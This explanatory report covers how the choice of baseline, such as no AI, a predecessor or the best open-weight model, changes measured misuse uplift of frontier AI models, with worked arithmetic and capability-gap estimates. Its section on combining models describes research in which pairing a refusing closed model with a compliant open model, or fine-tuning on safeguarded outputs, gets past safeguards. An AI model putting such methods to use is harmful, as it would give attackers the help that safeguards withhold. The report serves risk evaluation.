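# Earlier frontier models and open-weight models as baselines for measuring misuse uplift

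## What a baseline is and how it changes the measured uplift

Misuse uplift is how much access to a given AI model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, try to estimate it before release. They worry most about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons.

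The baseline is the set of tools that an evaluator assumes a would-be attacker already has. Someone who wants to break into a computer network, for example, already has search engines, manuals, forums and perhaps an AI model downloaded last year. The evaluator compares the new model against this baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the measured uplift a great deal.

Researchers also use "baseline" and "uplift" in other senses. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that some use "baseline" for a measurement of the same participants before they receive any AI, and that this cannot replace a separate comparison group. It also notes that OpenAI has used "uplift" for the change in a model's own scores from one version to the next, with no human user involved.

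Whether the models are open-weight or closed also matters a great deal. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a developer adjusts during training and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own hardware and modify it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets users reach the model through an app or a programming interface. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes a range of access between fully closed and fully open and puts the critical boundary at public download. Until the weights are publicly downloadable, the developer can update filters, watch for abuse, cut off a user or shut the model down, but it loses all of these controls afterward.

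*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterward, and that users can strip out the safety training and pass on the altered copy. Running the largest open-weight models still takes a lot of computing power and some expertise, so a model that anyone can download may not be a realistic tool for every attacker.

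### How evaluators measure uplift

Evaluators cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they rely on safer substitutes. The easiest to run is a proxy benchmark, an automated test of skills thought to matter for the harmful task, such as troubleshooting questions in virology. A high score is a reason for concern, but because the benchmark tests the model alone, it does not show that a person using the model would do better at the task. Developers also hire experts to try to get harmful help from a model, which is called red-teaming. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that reports of these exercises rarely include what a motivated person could have done with ordinary web search, so they do not measure the uplift.

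A human trial comes closest to measuring uplift. Researchers randomly assign participants to two or more groups, or arms. The control arm has only the baseline tools, while another arm also has the AI model. The estimated uplift is the difference in success between these two arms, so the baseline is whatever the researchers allow in the control arm.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an eight-week laboratory trial of this kind. (An LLM, or large language model, is the technology behind AI chatbots.) Participants in the control arm could use Google, Wikipedia and YouTube and could read discussion forums but not post, and the researchers blocked AI models on the devices and the network. The other arm had the same resources plus frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that companies use to screen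 out dangerous requests. The trial therefore compared frontier models plus the internet with the internet alone, and because no arm used an older model, it could not separate what the newest models added from what earlier ones would have provided.

### The uplift formula

Write R(S) for the chance that a person with the set of tools S completes the task. The kind of person, the task and the time allowed all stay fixed, and only the tools vary. The uplift of a model M over a baseline B is then:

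Uplift of M over B = R(B with M) − R(B)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of people succeed at a task using only the internet, 35% succeed when they also have an existing open-weight model, and 45% succeed when they have a new model in addition to both.

| Tools | Chance of success (invented) | Gain over the internet only | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 20% | – | – |
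| Internet and existing open-weight model | 35% | 15 points | 15 points |
| Internet, existing open-weight model and new model | 45% | 25 points | 10 points |

An evaluator who uses the internet as the baseline subtracts 20 from 45 and reports 25 percentage points of uplift. An evaluator who includes the open-weight model in the baseline subtracts 35 from 45 and reports 10 percentage points. Both tested the same model on the same task, and neither made a mistake.

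The steps add up to the total: (35 − 20) + (45 − 35) = 45 − 20. The 35 cancels because the end of one step is the start of the next. The same holds for any number of releases, so many small uplifts can add up to a large one. The sum works only if each step keeps the same kind of person, the same task and all the earlier tools, so uplifts from two trials can't be added this way if the second trial used a different kind of volunteer or an easier task.

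The formula adds M to B, so the person keeps everything they had. Many comparisons instead replace something in B with M. Subtracting an old model's score from a new model's score on the same benchmark is one example. For people, the corresponding quantity is R(internet with new model) − R(internet with old model). Suppose that 43% succeed with the internet and the new model but without the old one, again an invented figure. Replacing the old model then raises the success rate by 8 points, whereas keeping it and adding the new one raised the rate by 10. The other 2 points come from using the models together.

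The two calculations can give opposite results. Suppose 35% of people succeed with the internet and an existing open-weight model, 30% with the internet and a new specialized model, and 38% with all three. The new model lowers success by 5 percentage points if it replaces the existing one, but raises it by 3 if people use both. The difference matters in practice because people can combine models with different strengths to do more harm than any one model would allow, according to research cited in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). The old model remains available after an open-weight release, so the calculation that adds the new model describes what people have. If a company retires a closed model and offers a new one instead, the replacement calculation is closer to what that company's users have.

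How much uplift an evaluator attributes to each model also depends on which came out first. If the new model in the main example had come out first, its uplift would have been 43 − 20 = 23 points, and the open-weight model would then have added only 2, for the same total of 25.

### Points and multiples

Vaccaro and colleagues propose dividing performance with the AI by performance without it, instead of subtracting, because a ratio has no units and can be compared across unlike tasks. In the example, the new model's ratio is 45/20 = 2.25 over the internet alone and 45/35, or about 1.29, over the internet plus the open-weight model. The open-weight model's own ratio over the internet is 35/20 = 1.75. Successive ratios are multiplied, not added as differences are, so the overall ratio is 1.75 × 1.29 = 2.25, allowing for rounding.

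If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest scrutiny. But whether the ratio is infinite depends on the baseline. If nobody can succeed with the internet alone, one person in a hundred can with an existing model, and twenty in a hundred can when the new model is added, then the ratio is infinite compared with the internet alone but 20 compared with the existing model.

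A ratio also doesn't show how common success was initially. A rise in the success rate from 0.1% to 0.5% is fivefold, and so is a rise from 20% to 100%. The difference in percentage points reflects the number of extra successes, which is usually what matters for harm. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give an example of a limit on acceptable risk in which the likelihood of a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points.

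A published uplift multiple may compare odds rather than accuracies. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of biology problems solved on a computer, reports that novices with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. The underlying accuracies were just over 17% with AI models and about 5% without, a gain of about 12 points, or roughly 3.4 times the accuracy. The larger multiple is evidently an odds ratio, since the study gives an odds-ratio confidence interval for it. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and 17% means odds of about 1 to 5, so the odds ratio is nearly 4 before allowing for rounding. The gain also varied by test, and on one long-form virology test the two groups scored about the same.

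Uplift ratios from a single trial can sometimes be used to compare two models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists ratios of 2.53 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. If both ratios use the same control arm, dividing one by the other suggests that people did about 1.5 times as well with Opus 4 as with Sonnet 4. This result describes using Opus 4 "in place of" Sonnet 4, so it does not show how much Opus 4 would add for someone who kept using Sonnet 4.

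### Marginal risk, absolute risk and capability thresholds

Uplift concerns one person making an attempt, while risk also depends on how many people try and how much damage each success does. Williams and colleagues define marginal risk as a difference in risk relative to a baseline, and absolute risk as the total amount. Suppose 100 people with access to all the tools attempt the task in the example, and 45 succeed once the new model is out. The absolute figure is 45, regardless of who made the models they used. The marginal figure is 25 more successes than with the internet alone, or 10 more than with the internet and the open-weight model. Changing the baseline changes only the marginal figure.

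Williams and colleagues argue that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence for estimating their absolute probability. A trial still measures only part of marginal risk. A well-publicized release might lead more people to attempt misuse, and R(S) would not include that increase.

Developers connect measurements to decisions through capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which they have said they will require stronger safeguards. Some thresholds include a baseline. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to "tools available in 2021". If the internet-only row of the example represents those tools, the relevant uplift is 25 points,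 and the open-weight model does not affect it.

OpenAI worded its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity differently. A model can reach it by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, regardless of what other tools people have. In August 2026 the company could not rule out that level for Astra, then an upcoming model, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework does use a baseline at an earlier stage, because it reserves this kind of tracking for harms that people could not already cause with existing tools and no frontier AI. It again gives 2021 as the example.

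### The possible baselines

Five baselines come up repeatedly in the field, each suited to a different question:

- No AI: how much does the new model add to what a person can do with the internet, books and ordinary software?
- Tools of a fixed year: how much does it add to what a person could have done in, say, 2021 or 2023?
- The predecessor, meaning the same developer's previous model: how much does this release add to what the developer's users already had?
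- A competitor's closed model: how much does it add to what people can already get from another company, under that company's safeguards?
- The best open-weight model: how much does it add to what anyone can already download and modify, and nobody can withdraw?

Williams and colleagues also list human performance on a task as a baseline. This is a standard for judging what a model can do, rather than a set of tools that an attacker has.

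*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates pre-AI baselines, which exclude modern AI, from post-AI baselines, which include the most risk-enabling models already available. "Existing-model baseline" is a plainer term for the second kind, and it covers any baseline that includes an already available AI model. A year alone does not establish whether a baseline includes modern AI. The same paper gives 2023-level technology as an example of life without modern AI, while Williams and colleagues describe a baseline in which people have the AI models of 2023.

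A baseline without AI is also getting harder to reproduce. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, notes that search engines now build AI into their results and that AI-written text is spreading across the web. Participants in a control arm without AI may therefore still see some AI output. If a fifth of the control arm in the example used the open-weight model, the arm's success rate would be 23% instead of 20%, and the trial would measure 22 percentage points of uplift instead of the true 25.

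*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers use a mixture of baselines, and the paper on pre-AI and post-AI baselines found that they do not consistently specify which kind they mean. Microsoft's 2025 policy, which Williams and colleagues quote, explicitly counts open-weight models among the existing tools. Amazon's policy, from the same month, refers to uplift beyond "publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". It is unclear whether those tools include AI models, so the new model in the example could have an uplift of either 25 points or 10 under Amazon's policy.

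## When an existing model is the right baseline

In the example, 45% of people succeed with all the tools, including the new model. That is 25 percentage points more than with the internet alone, but only 10 more than with the internet and an open-weight model that people can already download. The smaller figure is the right one if people who want to do harm would otherwise use the open-weight model. The reasoning behind it, known as the marginal-risk argument, has two premises and a conclusion:

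- A model that can help with the harmful task is already available.
- People who want to do harm would use that model if they could not get the new one.
- So the new model adds only what it can do beyond the existing one.

Marginal risk may be large if the new model is much more capable than the existing one. If the two are equally capable and nobody gains by using both, the marginal risk is zero, however dangerous the models are.

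### Where the argument comes from

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out the argument, which arose in a dispute over whether companies should release model weights. The paper compares the misuse that open-weight models make possible with what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow. For example, a model might give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information is on the internet, so the model's answers alone don't show that it adds risk.

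They proposed six steps for analyzing any kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including how someone would carry it out, who they are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defenses that already exist, such as spam filters and laws.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given those existing risks and defenses.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to any new risk, including by using AI themselves.
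6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven published studies, each about a different kind of misuse, against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete. The four on targeted phishing emails, cybersecurity, disinformation and biosecurity gave no evidence of marginal risk. The phishing study also left out existing defenses, such as the filters that catch phishing emails whether a person or a model wrote them. The biosecurity study had the most gaps, missing four of the six steps. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that these studies were not enough on their own to show that open-weight models had increased the risk, without concluding that the studies were wrong.

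They also worked through two cases themselves. For automated searches for software flaws, they rated the marginal risk of open-weight models as low. Attackers had used automated tools to find flaws for years, defenders could use the same models to find and fix them, and there was no known case of malicious users succeeding with an open model. Keeping the models closed would not clearly have helped, because a developer can't easily tell an attacker looking for flaws from a security researcher.

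"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) rated the marginal risk from open models as considerable for sexual images of people made without their consent. Photo-editing software had already made such images possible, but open image models could be adapted to depict a particular person, and nonexperts could then use the adapted version with little effort. Many of these models ran on a phone or laptop, and there had already been victims.

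Reusing the low rating for software flaws today would be a mistake. The rating depended on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, which is much less certain now that OpenAI has been unable to rule out its "Critical" cybersecurity level for Astra. The framework also has no way to weigh marginal risk against the benefits of a release, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, and it covers only the kinds of misuse someone has thought of.

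The general approach caught on quickly. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that the risks of openness should be judged relative to existing alternatives. The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, is more guarded, presenting marginal risk as one approach among others and calling it complex in practice. In November 2026 Tse and colleagues repeated the core claim that an open model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates what is already "cheap and accessible elsewhere", but they found that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools.

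### Whether people would use the existing model

The argument holds only if the existing model can actually help with the task. Williams and colleagues warn that a developer who relies on another company's published claims may overestimate that company's model, because the claims may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. Overestimating the existing model makes the new one's uplift look too small. Developers find it hard to judge even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had definitely passed the threshold that required them.

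Even a capable existing model matters only if people would use it. Williams and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London, asked when a company could weaken its safeguards to match an equally capable competitor's without increasing the total risk of misuse. They identified three conditions:

- Bad actors know about the competitor's model.
- They can switch to it with little friction.
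- They gain nothing by using the two models together.

They rated the first two conditions "questionable" and the last "unlikely" to hold. The same conditions apply to choosing a baseline, since an evaluator who includes an existing model also assumes that people would use it.

A bad actor may not know which model is most capable, because information about dangerous capabilities may not be public. They may then choose a famous model over a more capable but lesser-known one. In that case, weakening the famous model's safeguards improves their chances of success, even though a better tool was already available.

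Switching is probably easy in most cases, according to Williams and colleagues, but moving from a closed model to an open-weight one can be relatively hard. How hard it is depends on who is switching. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on ready-made software, from skilled developers with a single powerful machine, professional engineering teams, and organizations with resources comparable to an AI developer's. Many people in the first two groups can't run the largest open-weight models on their own hardware. But people can also rent computing power or use a hosting service, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, and a more skilled group can publish a modified copy for others to use. Switching may therefore become easier in the months after a release.

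These conditions can hold for some people and not for others. Suppose that 40% of those attempting the task in the example know about the open-weight model and can run it, while everyone can get the new model. Before the release, the overall success rate is:

0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 20% = 26%

After the release, the first group has both models and succeeds 45% of the time. The second has only the internet and the new model, and succeeds 43% of the time:

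0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 43% = 43.8%

The new model's uplift is therefore 17.8 percentage points. An evaluator who assumed that everyone had the open-weight model would report 10 points. More generally, if a share q of people would use the existing model, the uplift in this example is 10q + 23(1 − q). The formula assumes that both groups are equally skilled, which is unlikely, because people who can run a large open-weight model probably know more about computers than people who can't. The realistic baseline for a novice may also be very different from the one for a professional team.

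### Using two models together

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested whether two models can do more harm together than either can alone. They paired a capable closed model, which refused nearly all of the harmful requests, with a weaker open-weight model that usually complied. For each task, they measured how often each model succeeded alone and how often the pair did. They also let single models work in several steps, to check that any gain came from combining different models and not just from splitting the task into steps.

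The tasks included writing code with a deliberate security flaw (300 tasks), writing hacking scripts (130) and making sexual images of people in unrealistic settings (100). For each model, the table gives the better of its single-model results.

| Task | Open-weight model | Closed model | Open model alone | Closed model alone | Both together | Gain over the open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
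| Flawed code | Llama 2 70B | Claude 3 Opus | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% | 39.4 points |
| Flawed code | Mistral 7B | Claude 3 Opus | 24.3% | 0% | 49.7% | 25.4 points |
| Flawed code | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3 Opus | 25.3% | 0% | 31.3% | 6.0 points |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% | 10.7 points |
| Sexual images | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | DALL-E 3 | 2.0% | 0% | 30.0% | 28.0 points |

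The first row shows how misleading it can be to compare models separately. Claude 3 Opus added 39 percentage points for someone who already had Llama 2 70B, but an evaluator looking only at their separate scores, zero for Opus and 3.3% for Llama, would conclude that Opus added nothing. The difference between replacing a model and adding one is far larger here than the 2 points in the invented example.

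The gain also varied a lot, and Mixtral gained only 6 points on the same coding tasks. Another limit of the experiment is that an AI model wrote the tasks and GPT-4 graded the code. Jones and colleagues also didn't try very hard to get around the closed models' safeguards, so an attacker who tried harder might not have needed a second model.

More recent results agree, with similar variation. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found that adding a safeguarded closed model to a nearly state-of-the-art open-weight one raised success by 0 to 47 percentage points, with larger gains where the open model refused more often. This suggests that part of the gain would disappear with a version of the open model that did not refuse. The questions were also unusually likely to show a gain, because Brown and colleagues started with 4,800 candidates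 and kept only 50 biology questions that weak models got wrong, safeguarded models refused, and stronger, compliant models could answer. They had good reason to be this selective, since web searches and open models without safeguards could already solve most existing misuse tests, so those tests could not show what a stronger model added.

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning an open model on a safeguarded frontier model's outputs could close about 40% of the gap in hazardous chemistry capability between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model.

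An evaluator can't assume that a model adds nothing because it refuses harmful requests or scores no higher than an existing one. The evaluator has to test the two models in combination. Where the pair does no better than the existing model alone, as in some of Brown and colleagues' comparisons, the marginal-risk argument is well supported.

### Why the argument is stronger for open-weight models

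Suppose the existing model in the example were closed, and 35% of people succeeded with it only because its safeguards were weak. If its developer fixed the safeguards, people would have only the internet again, and 20% would succeed. The new model would then add 43 − 20 = 23 percentage points instead of 10, even though it hadn't changed. Anyone who had released the new model because the existing one was just as unsafe would no longer have that justification.

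Bengio and colleagues point out that the developer of a closed model can push such a fix to every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can't make anyone adopt an update. Anyone who has downloaded the old version can keep using it. An attacker who relies on a closed model may also lose access halfway through a project. An evaluator should include a closed model in the baseline only to the extent that attackers can keep using it for the task.

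The difference between open-weight and closed models is a matter of degree. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove an open-weight model, which deters many casual users but not a motivated person who finds a copy elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe without checking how well its safeguards work. A closed model whose weaknesses have lasted for a year may be a realistic baseline for the next few months.

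Irreversibility also matters when the new model is the open-weight one. Releasing the weights of a model that is exactly as capable as an existing closed model can still add risk, because nobody can monitor, patch or withdraw the released version. The argument for using an existing model as the baseline works best when that model is open-weight, whether or not the new one is. It does not help the first company to release the weights of a model with a given dangerous capability, because there is no earlier open-weight model to compare it with.

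### When several models would each be enough

Suppose two companies each have a model that would raise the success rate from 20% to 45%, and that using both models gives no further benefit. If each company includes the other's model in its baseline, each finds a marginal risk of zero, and neither assessment counts the 25-percentage-point increase that the two models have caused.

This is a case of overdetermination, in which an outcome has more causes than it needs. It is consistent with the earlier result that the uplifts of successive releases add up to the total, because that calculation assigns all 25 points to the model released first and none to the later one. The 25 points are left out of both companies' measurements only when each company treats the other's model as already available.

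Williams and colleagues illustrate the problem with a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause the cancer mesothelioma. Each mine could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway because of the other four. Courts often use a "but-for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, and none of the five mines would be liable under it. Some jurisdictions drop the test in such cases and hold each company liable. Williams and colleagues see this as a possible legal risk for AI companies, though they do not offer a full legal analysis.

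Companies can also create this problem in advance. Koessler and colleagues worry that if each company's risk estimates account for the models it expects from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, puts the objection in moral terms, arguing that other people's recklessness doesn't excuse one's own. Its main example is a laboratory with poor security and a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. Discovering that another laboratory is just as careless doesn't make the first one acceptable.

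But the marginal-risk argument doesn't excuse the laboratory either. If accidents at the two laboratories are independent, the chance of at least one pandemic in a month is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%, so the second laboratory adds 0.99 percentage points, almost its entire 1% risk. Accidents at one laboratory don't replace accidents at the other. Misuse can be different, because someone who already has one suitable model may have no use for a second. Williams and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI. Harm from a chatbot's bad medical advice grows with the number of people exposed to it, so bad advice from a competitor's chatbot doesn't cancel out the harm from one's own.

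The post also estimates that, with three to ten leading AI developers, one developer's marginal risk should be about a third to a tenth of the total. A commenter replied with a hypothetical case. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligent AI, and whichever gets there first has a 90% chance of failing to make it safe, with catastrophic results. The commenter's formula gives these totals (the figure for one developer follows from the same formula):

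| Number of developers | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 0.96 × 0.9 = 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 0.992 × 0.9 = 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds less than 3 points to a risk of 89%, not a third of it. The post's author accepted the correction and replied that simple division is more accurate when the risks are smaller. This is correct, since three independent risks of 1% each total 2.97%, and the third adds 0.98 points, or about a third.

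This arithmetic concerns AI takeover, so its numbers don't apply to misuse, but the pattern does. When several models could each enable the same harm, the first accounts for most of the added risk, and a later one can add little even when the total risk is very high.

The best reply to the objection is that withholding a new model doesn't remove the open-weight model from anyone's computer. In the example, 35% of people would still succeed without the new model, so 10 points is the correct answer if the company wants to know what its release would change. The asbestos case is mainly about who should be held responsible and pay compensation, which is a different question. Even in that case, better precautions at one mine would not have saved the worker.

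This reply works only for models that are already out and can't be withdrawn, because competitors who are expected to release a model can still change their minds. It also depends on who is deciding. A government, or a group of companies acting together, could affect both releases in the two-company case and should count the full 25 points. A single company's choice can also influence what others do. The commenter who worked out the takeover figures agreed that the calculation leaves out the possibility of coordination, and that with more developers, it is more likely that one of them won't cooperate. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next one, so small increases can accumulate.

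### A short test

An existing model belongs in the baseline if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

- Has someone tested the existing model on the relevant task and found that it helps?
- Will it still be available? For an open-weight model the answer is almost always yes. For a closed one, it depends on whether the developer is likely to fix its safeguards or cut off misuse.
- Would the particular people the evaluator is worried about know of it and be able to run it?
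- Has the evaluator measured what the new model adds when people use both, instead of comparing their separate scores?
- Is the existing model's availability outside the control of whoever is making the decision?

If only some of the people would use the existing model, the evaluator can weight the two groups, as in the 40% example. If the answer to any other question is no, the evaluator should take the main figure from a baseline without the existing model, and can also report the comparison with that model.

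## Choosing which existing models to compare against

An evaluator choosing existing models for the baseline has to set a cut-off date, list the models available on that date, rank them on the skills the harmful task requires, check who could run each one, and keep more than one.

### The cut-off date and the list

The cut-off date is the last day a model can be released and still be included in the comparison. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a risk assessment of 18 models, used July 10, 2025, and excluded all later models and significant updates.

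The evaluator also has to decide whether "available" means that access is on sale or that the weights are published. The Chinese company Moonshot began selling access to its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, and promised to publish the weights by November 4, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). The model would therefore count as closed with a cut-off of October 31, but as open-weight with a cut-off of November 5 if Moonshot kept its promise. It helps to record both the release date and the weight publication date for every model on the list.

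Public leaderboards are good enough for drawing up a list of candidate models, because the aim at that stage is only to avoid missing a strong one. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) picked GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out. When OpenAI assessed its own open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, the leading open-weight models included DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, according to Zhang.

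### Ranking the models on the harmful task

Leaderboards are less useful for ranking, because most of them average many unrelated tests into one score. Even two indexes from the same company can rank the same models differently. Willison reported that Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, scored Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 on its Intelligence Index. But Fable 5.1 scored at least as high as Kimi on the firm's Progress Index, which it designed for comparisons over time.

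Tests of the relevant skills can produce a very different order. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 and several closed models for CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on known flaws in a browser engine (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
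| Security puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Difficult science problems (FrontierScience) | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at building attacks but behind it on the security puzzles, so even "cybersecurity" can be too broad a category for ranking models. An evaluator worried about one kind of attack should rank the models on the test closest to it.

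The same problem probably explains some conflicting headlines about GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found it performed on par with leading US models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws. Two weeks later, CAISI judged it significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed models. Both results could be right, because finding a flaw and building a working attack on it are different skills.

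CAISI also combined its tests into overall scores, using item response theory, a method from psychological testing. It assumes that each model has a single capability level θ and each task a difficulty δ, and that:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then rescaled the results so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten and an increase of about 120 points doubles them. Under this formula, a model with a higher θ has a better chance on every task, so no single set of scores can represent what happened with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Fitting a separate set for each domain reduces the problem, and CAISI did this for cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 scored level with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) on overall capability, but with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on cybersecurity.

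### How far open-weight models are behind

The gap between open-weight and closed models gives a quick idea of how strong an open-weight baseline is. Researchers usually express this gap in months but calculate it in several ways.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Progress Index to estimate the gap in general ability. The method counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 64 days before Moonshot released the weights on November 4. By December 3 the gap was 93 days, or about three months, because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Anyone citing a gap in months should therefore give its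 date and say whether it was measured at release or later.

The research group Epoch AI measures general ability with its own Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, the group estimated that the gap had averaged four months since January, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch AI has a separate index for cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, which replaced GLM-5.2, was the best open-weight model on this index in October 2026, and that the best closed models had reached the same score six to seven months earlier. Moonshot has since released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so GLM-5.3 may no longer be the leader.

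AISI measured the cybersecurity gap with 70 short tasks, allowing five attempts at each, and with attacks on simulated computer networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. On the 32-step attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. Through most of 2025, AISI's internal tests had shown a gap of 6 to 10 months.

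There is much less evidence for biology. The best available estimate for 2026 comes from the nonprofit SaferAI, which evaluated GLM-5.2 and found it "only a few months" behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. The finding is reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which relied on a TechCrunch report. The article gives no scores and no separate figure for biology, so an evaluator could not base a release decision on this estimate.

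| Domain | Open-weight model | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3, 2026 | Raschka |
| General | Best available since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months | CAISI |
| Cybersecurity, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
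| Cybersecurity, long attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months | AISI |
| Biology | GLM-5.2 | "A few months" | SaferAI, in The Next Web |

### Why the gap varies and what it does to uplift

Epoch AI's figures suggest that open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity than in general, but CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest the opposite. Timing may partly explain the difference. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. After a jump like that, the lag in months can grow even while open-weight models improve, until one of them gets past the jump.

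AISI's two results suggest that the length of the tasks also matters. A model can have the technical skills for each step of an attack and still lose track of the plan. AISI could not tell whether the models had stopped partway through because they lacked the skills or because they lost track of the plan.

Some tests are also too easy to show a gap. All four models in the table of CAISI's scores got between 90% and 96% on GPQA Diamond, with margins of error of about 2 points. This is a particular problem for biology, where written questions are the easiest tests to run. A small gap in exam knowledge doesn't mean an open-weight model is nearly as good at troubleshooting a failed experiment.

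A gap in months can't be converted directly into uplift, because in Raschka's method the gap depends only on when a closed model first matched the open-weight one, not on how far closed models have advanced since. Claude Fable 5.2, the leader on December 3, scored 368 to Kimi's 337. If it had scored 468, Kimi would still have been 93 days behind, but Claude Fable 5.2 would probably have added much more to what people could do.

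The difference in scores on a relevant test is more informative. Mythos Preview scores 1.5 points higher than GLM-5.2 on GPQA Diamond but 35.8 points higher on ExploitBench. These differences are only a rough guide to how much a person would gain from using Mythos Preview instead.

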